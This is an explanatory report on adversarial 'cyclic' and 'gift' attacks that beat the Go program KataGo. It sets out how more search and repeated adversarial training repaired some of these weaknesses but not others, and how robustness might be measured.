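The opponent's win rate might fall when KataGo searches more simply because KataGo builds fewer rings, or because its moves differ more from those the opponent expects. To test whether search helps KataGo recognise the trap, the team studied single positions. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and had KataGo choose a move there with more visits. The expert also tested six positions where the losing move came only three moves before the capture.

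| KataGo's visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search usually corrected the mistake. Two positions in the first group remained unsolved. KataGo played a losing move in one and postponed the decision in the other. The unsolved short trap needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. The expert chose positions for their clear right and wrong moves, so the results may not hold for less clear positions.

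The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. This 1,000-fold increase in search corrected none of the mistakes, whereas an increase of about 300-fold had corrected eight in the first ten positions. The difference probably comes from how the opponents were trained. The opponent that produced the first ten positions had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits, while the final opponent had faced up to 131,072 and learned to set traps further ahead. In 25 games won by each opponent, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it against the earlier opponent and 8.4 moves before it against the final one, which was playing against 10 million visits.

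These five positions are hard for the other search methods to find. Comparing short and long searches would show no disagreement, because KataGo is wrong after both, and using KataGo as the reference evaluator would hide the error for the same reason. The opponent exposed the error by playing the game to the end, and a human expert could then identify the losing move because the right move was easy for a person to see.

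### Training on the found positions

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on cyclic positions by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from them. Wu had chosen the positions by hand and added pairs of positions in which similar groups had different numbers of adjacent empty points. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 6 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, and none of its 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits.

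The team then trained the same opponent for another 1,155 processor days against the repaired networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but they now tended to form along a side of the board instead of in a corner.

Wu kept adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training as players found new kinds, until a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games started from them. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network with two new opponents. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both opponents to the training, and Tseng's team then tested the May 2024 network. In the table, "earlier" means the opponent was not trained further after KataGo's repair.

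| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Earlier gift attack | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Earlier cyclic attack | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of failure. KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones, apparently playing as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This allows a group that had seemed dead to survive. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the sacrifice would gain nothing even if the recapture were allowed. Extra search protects KataGo better against this attack than against cyclic attacks.

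The new cyclic opponent needed only 293 processor days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for the previous one, but this doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat. Both started from the opponent retrained in 2023, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the previous one took longer because of a slow training schedule and a narrow version of the attack. The new one also won more often against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, taking 35 per cent of its games compared with 27 per cent for the previous one.

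### More rounds and a different network

KataGo's own training used few cyclic positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried training on many more. For nine rounds, they alternated between training a KataGo network against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the improved network. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the opponent.

With at least 16 search visits, the final network usually beat every opponent it had trained against. The training also made some new attacks fail against deeper search, but others still worked. The next opponent in the series won 59 per cent of its games when the network had 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it had 65,536. A separately trained opponent, which used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the network, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096.

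The training also weakened the network's ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the final network when both had 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

Training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. KataGo can learn to stop a known attack fairly quickly, so most of the computing goes into finding enough different attacks. The rings vary in size and location, as do the stones inside them. A person can handle all these variants in much the same way, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, but the networks didn't generalise well from one variant to the next.

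Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process the board through small overlapping patches. They trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained cyclic opponent won 78 per cent of games against this program, even when the program had 65,536 visits. They describe the mixed network built by Ju and colleagues as more robust than a conventional one on cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

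### A set of found positions as a test

The two earlier opponents won 0 and 3 per cent of their games against the May 2024 network, but the new one won 75 per cent with the same basic attack. Tests against only the earlier two would have missed this weakness. An engine that passes a test on failures it has trained on has learned those positions and perhaps some similar ones, but it may still have the underlying weakness.

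Testing on positions held back from training is useful only if they differ enough from the training positions. The cyclic opponent trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside every ring. If half of its games were used for training and half for the test, KataGo could pass by learning that one shape. A stricter test would hold back every position from some opponents. It would also include similar rings that are safe, because a network that judged every ring to be in danger would pass a test without them.

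The old positions can still be used to check whether later training has brought back a known failure, but finding out whether the weakness remains requires a new search against the repaired engine. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. A successful attack gives only an upper limit, since another attack may need less computing. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the opponent may have trained badly. In the nine-round experiment, several opponents did poorly against the network they were trained to beat, but the last opponent could beat all of those networks.

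### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These results are now out of date as measurements of KataGo's strength, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a network released after May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger networks that the project began releasing that month, because their software would have needed changes. The KataGo project has since released stronger networks and adopted transformers. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect transformers alone to remove the cyclic weakness, though the program it tested was much weaker than KataGo's current networks.

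A first step could be to run the published opponents against a 2026 network, which would take little compute. The weakness would remain if they still won, but if they lost, someone would have to train them further against the new network to find out. The last successful attack took 293 processor days of such training, during which KataGo's visits rose from 16 to 1,024 per move. With a larger network, each visit would take more compute.
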